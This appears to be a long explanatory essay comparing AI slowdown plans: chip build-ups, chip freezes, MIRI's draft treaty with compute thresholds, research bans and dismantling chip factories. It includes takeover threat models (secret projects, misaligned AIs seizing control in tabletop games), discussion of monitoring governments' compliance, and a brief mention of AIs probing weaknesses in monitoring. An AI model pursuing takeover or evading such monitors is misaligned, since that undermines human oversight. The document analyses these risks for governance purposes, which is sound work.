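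The calculation assumes that progress from compute leaks only when somebody steals the weights of a finished model. If a share c of progress comes from compute, w is the share of weights that leak and a is the share of algorithmic progress that leaks, then the total leakage is:

c × w + (1 − c) × a

If half of progress comes from each source, Total Research Transparency gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 67%, or about 38%. In the table below, the figures for algorithmic progress come from Plan A's transparency proposal, while the figures for weights and the totals for an even split are the author's own. The last two columns apply the same formula to different splits.

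| Policy | Algorithmic progress leaked | Weights leaked | Total leaked, half from compute | Total leaked, 90% from compute | Total leaked, 90% from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 16% | 61% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 6% | 42% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 1.5% | 13% |

A column heading in the original table mislabels the 67%, 47% and 14% as the fractions of algorithmic and data progress "defended". The transparency proposal gives them as the fractions leaked, and the totals make sense only if they are leaks. Otherwise, confining researchers would leak 86% of algorithmic progress and publishing everything would leak only 33%.

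Whether progress comes from compute or algorithms affects how much leaks about as much as secrecy does. If 90% of progress comes from compute, publishing nearly everything leaks 16%, which is less than filtered transparency leaks when progress is split evenly between the two. The two policies leak equally when about three-quarters of progress under full publication comes from compute. The author also estimates that full publication would give the wider world 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with 40% under filtered transparency and none under algorithmic security. If regulators can hold algorithms back, publication therefore improves oversight greatly while leaking only a modest amount.

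The even split in the original table is the author's estimate for Plan A itself. By that estimate, Plan A would fall short of its aim of getting most progress from compute. A rough calculation shows how strict the regulators would have to be. Training runs would grow a millionfold over about nine years. A treaty proposal that Forethought quotes puts the usual pace of algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year. Because gains from compute and algorithms multiply, it is fair to compare their shares by counting factors of ten, and a millionfold increase is six of them.

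| Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain from algorithms over nine years | Share of progress from compute | Total leaked with full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace, threefold a year | about 20,000-fold | 58% | 34% |
| Half the usual pace | about 140-fold | 74% | 25% |
| About a sixth of the usual pace | about 4.6-fold | 90% | 16% |

The critic who expected regulators to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two would put Plan A in the middle row at best. To reach 90%, regulators would have to hold algorithmic gains to about 19% a year while companies ran ever larger experiments. If Forethought is right about scale, the usual pace of algorithmic progress would speed up, and regulators would have to be even stricter.

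The leakage percentages in the transparency proposal are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts and would welcome forecasts from those who are. The proposal estimates that less than 100% of algorithmic progress would leak even with full publication, because it counts large datasets as part of that progress and they would stay partly secret. The formula also treats a leaked method as fully useful to a secret project, even if the method needs far more chips than the project has.

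The 10% figure for weights depends on physical security and on limiting data leaving the research data centres to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing a 10-terabyte model would take nearly four months, and stealing a 1,000-terabyte one would take more than thirty years. Astral Codex Ten's claim that such a theft would take decades is therefore true only of extremely large models. Hardware scaling tends to produce larger models than software scaling does, which gives it another small advantage.

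### One author's odds

The same author estimated the chance of a "great future" at 95% if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years. The estimate falls to 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on strict, uniform limits on compute, and to 20% if there is no slowdown. These figures are one person's judgements and don't come from a model or historical record.

The 95% estimate depends on several disputed assumptions. The deal has to last ten years, but one of the author's colleagues thinks such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in that time. Regulators have to recognise which research is dangerous, no secret project can overtake the legal ones, and the expert-level AIs have to do honest and useful work on alignment. Kokotajlo is less optimistic. He gives Plan A a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which leaves at most 85% for all other outcomes, good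 or mediocre.

If half of all deals broke down and the world then did no better than with no slowdown, the 95% would drop to 57.5% (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20%). The author thinks a failed slowdown could leave the world in more danger than no slowdown at all, so the result would be lower if the extra chips survived the breakdown.

The gap between 95% and 50% comes largely from how well governments run the slowdown. In the author's version of uniform limits, regulators can't tell safety research from capabilities research, so they restrict both equally. Plan A adds chips, but it also has regulators who can tell the two apart and subsidies for alignment and public research. The author gave no estimate for an equally well-run deal that freezes chips, funds safety research and lets algorithms improve slowly. The three numbers are therefore much stronger evidence for careful regulation than for adding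 chips and holding algorithms back.

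## The case for freezing chips and letting algorithms improve

In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson agrees with Plan A that governments will have to slow AI down at some point, and calls its basic logic sound. But he would start by freezing the number of chips and letting companies improve their algorithms slowly, because of what the extra chips could do if the deal failed.

### What builds up during a slowdown

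Plan A's slowdown starts around 2030, when AI is almost able to take over AI research. From then on, companies add chips quickly while regulators hold algorithms back. If the deal collapses and nobody destroys the new chips, companies can resume improving algorithms at full speed, with far more compute than they had in 2030. The intelligence explosion would then be faster than if the governments had never made a deal. Davidson calls the accumulated chips dry tinder and compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge, highly flammable structures to study the fire.

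Algorithms that are published but banned are a second source of sudden progress if a government breaks the deal. Suppose that government had a hundred times its original chips, and the banned methods were together ten times as efficient as the permitted ones. Its effective compute would be 1,000 times what it had before the deal, and it would keep the tenfold gain in efficiency even if a rival destroyed the new chips. A freeze on chips would prevent this build-up of unused algorithms only if regulators also let companies use most of the algorithms they discovered.

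During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire enough chips and knowledge to run an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this would make the slowdown less stable. One secret project might reach superintelligence within a week and overpower everyone else, so a government that suspected a rival of trying might decide to start its own first.

Plentiful chips could be dangerous even if every government kept to the deal. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that an easy algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect in Plan A's world than in a world that limited chips and let algorithms advance.

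*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post that predates Plan A, raises the same worry. It predicts a faster takeoff if developers pause work on software efficiency or if investment rises early, partly because developers can then run more AI researchers when the takeoff begins. Plan A would hold software back and expand the stock of chips at the same time.

### How much faster the explosion would be

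If every tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion s times faster, then a C-fold increase makes it faster by:

s^(log₁₀ C)

Davidson uses s = 5, so each tenfold increase makes the explosion five times faster. A hundredfold increase makes it 5² = 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have lasted a year lasts about two weeks. A 10,000-fold increase makes it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which shortens the year to about 14 hours.

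AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess of 6 for s, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about 3. The table applies the same formula to all of these values.

| Speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute | With 100 times the compute | A year becomes | With 10,000 times the compute | A year becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
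| 3 (Kokotajlo's guess) | 9 times faster | 6 weeks | 81 times faster | 4.5 days |
| 3.5 (low end of the group's interval) | 12 times | 30 days | 150 times | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson's figure) | 25 times | 15 days | 625 times | 14 hours |
| 6 (the group's best guess) | 36 times | 10 days | about 1,300 times | 7 hours |
| 8 (high end of the group's interval) | 64 times | 6 days | about 4,100 times | 2 hours |

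The growth in compute is also uncertain. Davidson's 10,000-fold increase comes from Plan A's projections, in which compute grows about fivefold a year at first and then by between 26% and 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. Davidson used the middle of that range. Compute would increase roughly 2,500-fold by 2040 at the low end and 40,000-fold at the high end. With s = 5, the explosion would then be about 240 times faster at the low end and 1,600 times faster at the high end.

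### Why the largest figures are doubtful

The AI Futures Project's figure of six is an estimate of how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow an explosion. In the group's model, a company with a tenth of the compute runs fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, so it finds better algorithms more slowly. It also has less compute for training, so it needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor k, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, the model's long-run slowdown works out at:

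(k × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

If improvements get no harder to find, β is zero and the slowdown is k. The faster they get harder to find, the larger β is and the closer the slowdown gets to the full factor of ten. With k = 4 and β = 1, for example, it is about 6.3.

The formula assumes that research effort responds to compute in the same way across the whole range. That is a reasonable approximation for a tenfold change, but Davidson's figure for 2040 depends on it holding for a 10,000-fold change, and for increases in compute as well as cuts. Companies have never run AI research with 10,000 times their current compute, so there are no observations to test the assumption.

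Some work also takes a minimum amount of time. If an experiment takes a week, researchers with more chips can run more experiments at once, but they still have to wait a week before they can use the results to design the next one. To fit a year of progress into 14 hours, the AIs would have to avoid nearly every such wait, and they would have no time to find out whether their shortcuts worked.

The hundredfold case is worrying enough, and it requires extrapolating only half as far. Kokotajlo, who used the lowest guess in the table, told Lawfare that the explosion was already fast enough and that a version ten times faster would be "even scarier."

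### When a faster explosion matters most

Davidson thinks dry tinder matters little to someone who already expects disaster. If an ordinary intelligence explosion had a 99% chance of killing everyone, a faster one could raise that chance by at most one percentage point. Dry tinder matters much more to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and relies on scarce compute to prevent an explosion.

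A simple calculation shows how much depends on this starting point. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is r₀ with no deal, r₁ if Plan A works, and r₂ if Plan A fails and the new chips survive. Plan A lowers the overall risk only if the chance of that kind of failure is less than:

(r₀ − r₁) / (r₂ − r₁)

In an invented example, an optimist puts the three risks at 10%, 5% and 50%, and a pessimist puts them at 70%, 15% and 90%. For the optimist, Plan A is worth trying only if the chance of such a failure is below 11%. For the pessimist, the limit is 73%. Two people with such different estimates could agree about how reliable the deal was and still disagree about whether to sign it.

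*Plan A by AI 2040*, a July 2026 review that largely endorses the plan, questions whether a faster explosion would be more dangerous. The reviewer expects the risk to depend on how much people know about aligning AI when the explosion starts, and people would know more after several years of slowdown. The AIs and the people running them might also choose to go more slowly than their chips allowed.

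If the reviewer is right, r₂ could be lower than r₀, and even a failed Plan A would have been worthwhile. But developers also need time to apply what they know. Kokotajlo expects them to need to pause and restart, which would be very hard to do during a two-week explosion. Governments that had just abandoned a deal out of mistrust would also have little reason to hold back.

### Whether compute limits an explosion

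Researchers disagree about whether AIs could cause an explosion by improving algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Economists have a standard formula for production that needs two inputs, which can be applied to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is the amount of thinking that human and AI researchers do, all relative to today. The number α sets the weight of each input, and ρ describes how easily compute and thinking can replace each other. If ρ is negative, extra thinking eventually stops helping, because researchers have more ideas than they can test. With equal weights, the pace cannot exceed K × 2^(−1/ρ). On today's chips (K = 1), that limit is twice the current pace if ρ is −1, 32 times if ρ is −0.2 and about 1,000 times if ρ is −0.1. If ρ is zero, there is no limit.

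Sceptics of an explosion take ρ from studies of other industries. A value of about −0.4, based on American manufacturing, would limit AI research to about six times its current pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, gives several reasons to doubt that such values apply:

- The studies typically covered changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would increase the amount of thinking many thousands of times. Davidson called extrapolating that far "truly heroic".
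- The studies measured the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so researchers could run more of them on the same chips.
- The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so researchers can run fewer experiments near that size than they could a decade ago. Algorithmic progress did not slow down as a result.

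Davidson concluded that ρ was probably between −0.2 and 0, so compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion but might limit the later ones. He tentatively estimated a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The warning about extrapolation applies equally to his later figure of 625, which assumes that an untested relationship holds across four factors of ten.

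Later work has not settled the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace compute with thinking. In the baseline model, they can do so easily, and an intelligence explosion on existing chips is plausible. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they can hardly do so at all, so even a vast number of AI researchers would add little speed without more chips. The data on research compute and wages were limited, and the result depends heavily on whether progress needs experiments at the largest scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* likewise argues that an explosion on existing chips is less likely if the most important advances show their value only with a lot of compute.

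*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) looked at the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people. This length and training compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. The paper's model implies that if growth in compute slows, growth in task length slows in proportion. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, the paper estimated a seven-year delay before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. This supports limiting chips to slow AI, but it isn't evidence against an intelligence explosion on existing chips, because the model assumes one can't happen. A model published in October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines when AI thinking can replace human thinking and leaves compute bottlenecks to future research.

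How much a chip freeze would achieve depends on whether compute is a hard limit on AI progress. If it is, a freeze caps the speed of any intelligence explosion, while ten times as many chips would raise the cap tenfold. If it isn't, AIs could still cause an explosion on the chips that existed when the freeze began. In that case, governments would have to control how companies used their existing chips as well as stop them from buying more. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models such an explosion, holding the compute for experiments constant.

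### Which choice is easier to reverse

Davidson is unsure whether chips or algorithms are the safer source of progress, and suspects the AI Futures Project is unsure too. He argues for starting with algorithms because of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The governments would begin without knowing whether they could detect cheating quickly and destroy chips reliably, whether they could find every secret project, or whether legal projects could develop algorithms that were useless to thieves. They would learn more over the following years. If they had frozen chips and then found that they could not trust models that reason in neuralese, they could lift the freeze and start relying on hardware. Building the factories and data centres would take a while, but the governments would not have to take anything away from anyone.

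Switching in the other direction would be much harder. Suppose the governments had spent several years adding chips and then discovered they could not destroy them quickly in an emergency. To remove the danger, they would have to demolish data centres and chip factories while the deal was still working and businesses depended on them. Davidson expects people to be very reluctant to give up such valuable assets.

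This is a good argument for delaying a large build-up of chips, but it omits part of the downside of waiting. During a freeze, progress comes from algorithms, and governments can't make researchers forget them. Lifting the freeze later would add chips to a world that already had the better algorithms. Governments can therefore still add chips after a freeze, but they gradually lose the option of returning to the original level of capability. The downside is smallest if the first few years of algorithmic progress are slow and governments use those years to test whether they could detect violations and destroy chips.

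### Leaks and lost safety benefits

Davidson accepts that relying on algorithms has a serious disadvantage, because they are likely to leak to covert projects. He suggests improving information security, favouring algorithms that need a lot of compute, and designing software and hardware together. Plan A's regulators would also encourage the last two measures.

Better security is hard to combine with Plan A's rule that companies publish their research. By the earlier leakage estimates, a plan that relied mostly on algorithms would leak nearly five times as much if companies published everything as if researchers stayed inside a guarded area. Governments that froze chips would therefore have a stronger reason to choose secrecy, which would remove much of the outside scrutiny that Plan A relies on. A strict freeze would also make it harder to design hardware and software together. Companies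 could adapt their software to the chips they already had, but a secret project might have hidden chips of the same kind and could use that software if it leaked.

Davidson also concedes that hardware scaling has "significant alignment benefits", which might outweigh the dangers he describes. Under a chip freeze, developers would start work on safe neuralese with help from a less capable AI than they would have under Plan A. But Plan A's AI would inherit a large stock of chips, and might find a slowdown as hard to maintain as people would.

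### Plan A*

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement described a similar idea called "Plan A*". The commenter works at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, and had spent many months working on Plan A. Plan A* would keep many of Plan A's measures, but governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress directly. Algorithms would still improve, but much more slowly, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The commenter guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

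The idea depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. A commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a 2026 forum post, estimated that over 90% of algorithmic progress follows from growth in compute. If that is right, regulators could slow most research by counting chips, without having to judge which new methods were dangerous. But if small experiments are enough to find important methods, Plan A* would gain much less time.

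The guess of 15 to 30 years came without a calculation, but the AI Futures Project's estimate allows a rough check. Suppose an intelligence explosion is about to begin and would take a year on the existing chips. If each tenfold cut in compute makes the explosion six times slower, stretching it to 15 years requires a cut of about 32-fold, and stretching it to 30 years requires about 80-fold. A freeze that left every existing chip available for AI research would therefore not be enough. Governments would also have to destroy most of the chips or keep nearly all of them away from research. Milder limits could be enough if governments imposed them years earlier, while AI was still far from automating research.

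### How Plan A's authors have replied

Kokotajlo accepts much of the criticism. He told 80,000 Hours that Davidson's proposal was "a very reasonable alternative plan" and that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more algorithmic progress. He also described how extra chips could cause harm even if no government cheated. Regulators might wrongly approve dangerous research, and the power to destroy chips would not help if nobody saw a reason to use it.

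He still prefers adding chips to improving algorithms, partly because algorithmic progress can't be undone and partly because he suspects that much of the risk comes from changes in the kind of AI. Running more and larger copies of a familiar design seems only slightly more dangerous to him, while a new design could make the methods that kept the old one safe ineffective. Freezing chips would also limit the economic benefits of AI, because companies could not run as many AI workers. They would have to make each one more capable to get the same amount of work done, which brings back the danger of new designs.

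The AI Futures Project has tested limits on compute in its tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. About ten of its roughly 100 games began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. In a recent one, the players restricted the compute used for AI development without making research transparent. Few people could work with the most advanced AIs, and alignment made little progress over several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo recalled that something similar had happened about twice.

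These games are weak evidence against Davidson's proposal, since the players cut off automated alignment research and could not see how companies used their compute. The games do show how governments could waste the time gained from a limit on chips by failing to protect safety research.

Kokotajlo has not adopted the chip freeze in his later comments. When 80,000 Hours asked what he would change in Plan A, he returned to the case for domestic regulation first and had second thoughts about including the scenario's far-future ending. He told Lawfare that governments could carry out Plan A without MACD, though that would be riskier.

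The AI Futures Project as a whole is open to the idea. In its suggestions for further work, the group proposed a scenario that limits AI mainly through compute, and said this approach would be easier to enforce than its own plan. It also wants researchers to study how much algorithmic progress would slow if governments restricted only the largest experiments. If the effect were small, Plan A's method of holding algorithms back might not work, and the group says governments might then need to limit total compute.

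## The case for dismantling the chip industry or restricting research

Hardware scaling and software scaling both let AI become more capable while a deal lasts. Supporters of Plan S want to halt both, though they disagree about how long the halt should last and what should happen to the chips. Plan A includes Plan S as an option because, as one co-author wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, it "might even be better than Plan A". Plan A's preferred version of Plan S would halt progress for at least three to five years and then resume it more slowly than Plan A would. The Lightcone employee who described Plan A* would also support a halt of more than 25 years.

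### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full treaty for a long halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published the draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press every other country to join. What a company could train would depend on the number of operations the training took:

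| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an agreed list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |

The upper limit is about a hundredth the size of today's largest training runs, and a hundred-millionth of what Plan A would allow by 2035. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further. The MIRI team calls its numbers best guesses. It set them low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

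Owners would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. That many chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a banned training run on uninspected chips would be possible but very slow. Factories could keep making chips under supervision, although the two governments could cap their output. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

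The draft treaty does not require anyone to destroy working chips. Scher and colleagues considered requiring this because a government that broke the treaty might then take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. They decided against it because they thought inspectors could track the chips well enough and existing AI services were too useful to give up.

That decision depends on the permitted models being fairly weak. In August 2025, the MIRI team did not think existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer, so inspectors could concentrate on finding new training runs. By September 2026, Leicht and Singer described models that increasingly helped build their successors. Inspectors would now also have to check what the permitted models were being used for. The MIRI team expects this to be more intrusive and perhaps impossible as models improve.

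### Why limits on compute would wear out

The draft also bans much AI research, because better algorithms would gradually defeat a fixed limit on compute. If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, the time until somebody can match one of today's 10²⁶-operation training runs with only N operations is:

log(10²⁶ / N) / log g

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Until 10²² operations are enough |
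|---|---|---|
| Usual pace, threefold a year | 4 years | 8 years |
| Half that pace | 8 years | 17 years |
| A sixth of that pace | 25 years | 50 years |

If research continued at the usual pace, then after about eight years a group with 16 H100s could match today's largest models with one week of training, without inspectors monitoring it. It would probably take longer, because some methods work well only in very large runs and a ban on such runs would slow research. But the MIRI team wants a halt that can last for decades, and even research at half the usual pace would make the limits ineffective before then.

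Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. The MIRI team expects a data centre with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and a group of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the team thinks monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

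Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By one estimate the MIRI team cites, the invention of the transformer cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during the halt would leave inspectors little time to adjust the limits, and an entirely new kind of AI might need far less compute than today's.

### How governments would enforce a research ban

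The ban would cover new training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover better AI chips, advances in making them, and ways to spread training across many small sites, all of which would make cheating harder to detect. Research on particular uses of AI, such as finding new drugs, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted work could continue under observation and which had to stop. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

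Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in the organisations that worried them most. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. If a company used a method that was not on the agreed list in a training run that inspectors had approved, they would also know that somebody had probably been doing forbidden research.

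Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviewing all 5,000 twice a year would take about 40 interviews each working day, which two large governments could manage. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take 560 such interviews a day, and millions more people know the basics. The MIRI team accepts that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new kind of AI without being noticed, so the ban is much better at stopping today's companies than at stopping every possible researcher.

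Inspecting a suspicious site would be harder than the draft treaty's timetable implies. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal request, up to 20 times a year. But the council that makes these requests would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other government could then use its own intelligence work and sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty would allow it to sabotage or bomb the site.

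### Destroying the factories

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy a large share of their AI chips, the factories that make them, and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. They would also destroy the equipment used to build those machines and break up the teams that know how to use it. Unlike Greenblatt's one-off cut, this would leave no factories to replace the lost chips.

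The chip industry is unusually vulnerable to such a plan. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. The idea of exploiting this to delay AI is older than the current debate. *Slowing Moore's Law* argued that governments could delay brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer, by regulating chip factories. It argued that these factories, which are expensive, are vulnerable to governments but not to terrorists.

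The commenter who gave the example of the Indian training data expected rules on algorithms to slow progress by no more than half. Their main argument is that governments control objects better than ideas. Officials would need expert judgement to decide whether a new dataset was dangerous, but much less to notice someone building a chip factory, which is a huge construction project with specialised suppliers.

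If the deal later collapsed, the commenter expected governments to need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would give them time to negotiate a new deal. Davidson warns in the Forethought essay that under Plan A, a few days of hesitation before destroying a rival's chips could be fatal. Dismantling would avoid that decision because the chips would already be gone.

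The estimate of 10 to 20 years came without a calculation, although it fits the MIRI team's guess of a decade or more. A government that expected the deal to fail could secretly keep designs and spare parts. Engineers would remember much of what they knew, and TSMC and ASML together employ well over 100,000 people. Rebuilding an industry is usually faster than inventing it, so the lower end of the range seems more likely if a government prepares.

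The commenter expected little harm outside the AI industry, which seems optimistic because factories make smartphone chips with some of the same processes as AI chips. The commenter also guessed that investors would lose at most twice as much as under Plan A. Another participant objected that investors would lose far more than twice as much by waiting a hundred years for very rapid growth as by waiting ten. At an illustrative discount rate of 3% a year, a ten-year delay reduces the present value of that growth by about a quarter, and a hundred-year delay reduces it by about 95%. The commenter accepted the point, but expected the initial stock market crash under Plan A to be 30 to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling. Politicians willing to face the Plan A crash might therefore be willing to face the larger one.

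### A secret project with no competition

Kokotajlo replied that dismantling the industry was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but that it would make hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips as powerful as H100s would gain little advantage, because it would have about a thousandth of the compute projected for legal AI research at the start of 2029.

With no legal AI research to compete against, the secret project could work slowly and still be ahead. Kokotajlo imagined it making its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040, while governments argued about how to restart AI safely. Its 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1 million to 10 million chips running 2030 methods. The project might be a few years from automating AI research, and everyone else would have almost no chips with which to catch up.

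The commenter doubted that such a project would last that long. As the commenter understood it, most AI chips fail after about five years of use, and the project could not buy new ones. Keeping some chips switched off as spares would leave less compute for research. The commenter also saw a more than 70% chance that spies would discover the project, in which case countries that had just blown up their own factories would probably bomb it.

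Even a successful project might struggle to use its AI to take over. The commenter argued that Plan A's world would be full of data centres and robots, so a secret superintelligence could seize a small share of them and expand quickly. In a world without them, it would have to build factories first, and other governments would probably notice.

Another participant doubted that fear of AI would stop either government from cheating. A government that believed AI was very dangerous would ask for a stricter limit, but it could still gain power by secretly going slightly over the agreed limit. The reply was that countries sometimes keep promises even when they would benefit from breaking them. That is true of some treaties, but a 30% chance of going undetected could tempt a government that expected to win control of the world.

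### Restricting publication and teaching

A different commenter thought that limits on data centres would fail if researchers could still share ideas freely, because somebody might publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. This commenter wanted governments to restrict advanced AI methods to researchers with security clearances and make passing them on a serious crime. The main purpose was to slow the whole field by making each company rediscover what its rivals already knew. OpenAI and Anthropic were able to build on the transformer design because Google's researchers had published it.

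The commenter's examples were military radar and nuclear weapons. The United States has protected radar since the Second World War by limiting what experts may publish or teach, and its rules on nuclear weapons are even stricter. Scher and colleagues explain that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or even use their own inventions. American courts have never decided whether automatic nuclear secrecy violates the right to free speech. They might have done so in 1979, when a publication planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

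Comparing AI research restrictions to nuclear secrecy makes them look more promising than they are, because a country that learns how to design a bomb still has to obtain uranium or plutonium. Somebody who learned an extremely efficient AI algorithm might already own enough chips to use it. Encryption is a closer match, since private researchers could develop and use it on ordinary computers. The United States controlled it as a military technology until 1996, but today it protects everyday messages and payments around the world. The MIRI team itself cautions that the precedents show such rules are possible, but not that they would work for AI.

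Kokotajlo thought the proposal would have some benefits, but worried that it would leave the public less able to judge the risks of AI and AI companies' safety claims. A critic who thought the AI Futures Project's plan had too few rules for settling disputes strongly supported its openness, arguing that people cannot understand what is happening in AI without reproducible research. The commenter who wanted secrecy replied that the public needs this information mainly if companies continue to build new models, which the commenter would ban. With both secrecy and a ban, people could learn less about AI but would have fewer new systems to judge. If governments adopted the secrecy without the ban, research would continue where the public could not see it.

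To reassure both governments, the commenter would station Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. But as another participant pointed out, both governments would then learn of any breakthrough. If the new algorithm needed only a few chips, each could run a superintelligence without the other knowing. Peace would depend on each government fearing the AI enough to leave it switched off, even though the other might not.

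The commenter had no solution to this, and estimated a 95% chance of human extinction within three years even if only the US and Chinese governments had such an algorithm. The secrecy was meant to delay the discovery and could do little once somebody had made it.

MIRI's draft partly shares the problem, although it bans dangerous research instead of hiding it. A researcher who accidentally discovered a forbidden method would report it to the international office. The office would have to pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments, so both would then have the method. Letting the office withhold technical details could fix this, but each government would have to trust the office not to favour the other.

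### What the extra time is for

The MIRI team wants the halt to last until alignment researchers have reliably solved relevant problems for years and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The team writes that a five-year pause might substantially reduce the danger, but that solving the problem could take decades. Unlike Plan A, the team's proposal does not rely on AI to speed up this research, because the first AIs able to help might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to work on it.

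The team hopes the treaty will last as long as necessary but admits that it may not. Leaders might one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence first. The chips would still exist, so companies could resume large training runs soon after a breakdown. Dismantling the industry would slow the restart if the treaty collapsed early, but it would give safety researchers less to work with in the meantime. One participant in the discussion argued that a slow restart would be worth much less if nobody had used the pause to develop capable AI and do useful research with it.

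The commenter who proposed dismantling the chip industry hoped that over the next hundred years the world might make as much progress towards democracy and peace as Europe has made since 1926, and that China and the United States might become as friendly as France and Germany. Europe's progress over that period was interrupted by the Second World War, so the average trend is a poor guide to how safe any particular decade would be. The commenter conceded that the plan looked less promising to anyone who expected an early breakdown or doubted that the world was improving.

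Another participant would use a long pause to make people more intelligent, perhaps through genetics, so that they could make better decisions about AI. One of Plan A's authors thought that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 30 years, probably much longer, and might not help, since many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already highly intelligent. The author expected more from better public understanding of AI and from monitoring that protects privacy, which governments could develop during a shorter pause.

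The commenter who wanted to restrict publication valued any delay because it left time for "some miracle", with no particular improvement in mind. That hope doesn't require a deal to last for any fixed period, whereas the other plans need enough time to finish a specific job. If a halt collapsed after ten years, human researchers would probably not have finished the alignment work, by Kokotajlo's estimate, and the expert-level AIs that Plan A would have used for it would not exist.

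## Would governments detect cheating and destroy the chips?

If governments dismantle the chip industry at the start, nobody has to decide later whether to do it. Plan A leaves that decision until one side has already broken the deal. In the Forethought essay, Davidson identifies three challenges: the other side has to notice the breach quickly, be able to destroy the cheater's chips quickly, and choose to do so. He worries most that it would not choose to destroy them.

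### Noticing a breach in time

Three days hardly matter in an intelligence explosion that lasts a year. But with a hundred times the compute, by Davidson's figures, it would last about two weeks, and three days would be about a fifth of that. A slow response would also let the cheater copy its new models and methods to a safe place before it lost its chips, so it could rebuild with a head start.

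If Plan A's public logs are accurate, they should reveal alarming research almost immediately. Davidson doubts that any monitoring system would stay reliable against a determined government, especially one with millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses. He suggests that developers everywhere build their AIs to refuse to search for these weaknesses, but admits this is tricky because people who want to strengthen the monitoring have to study them too.

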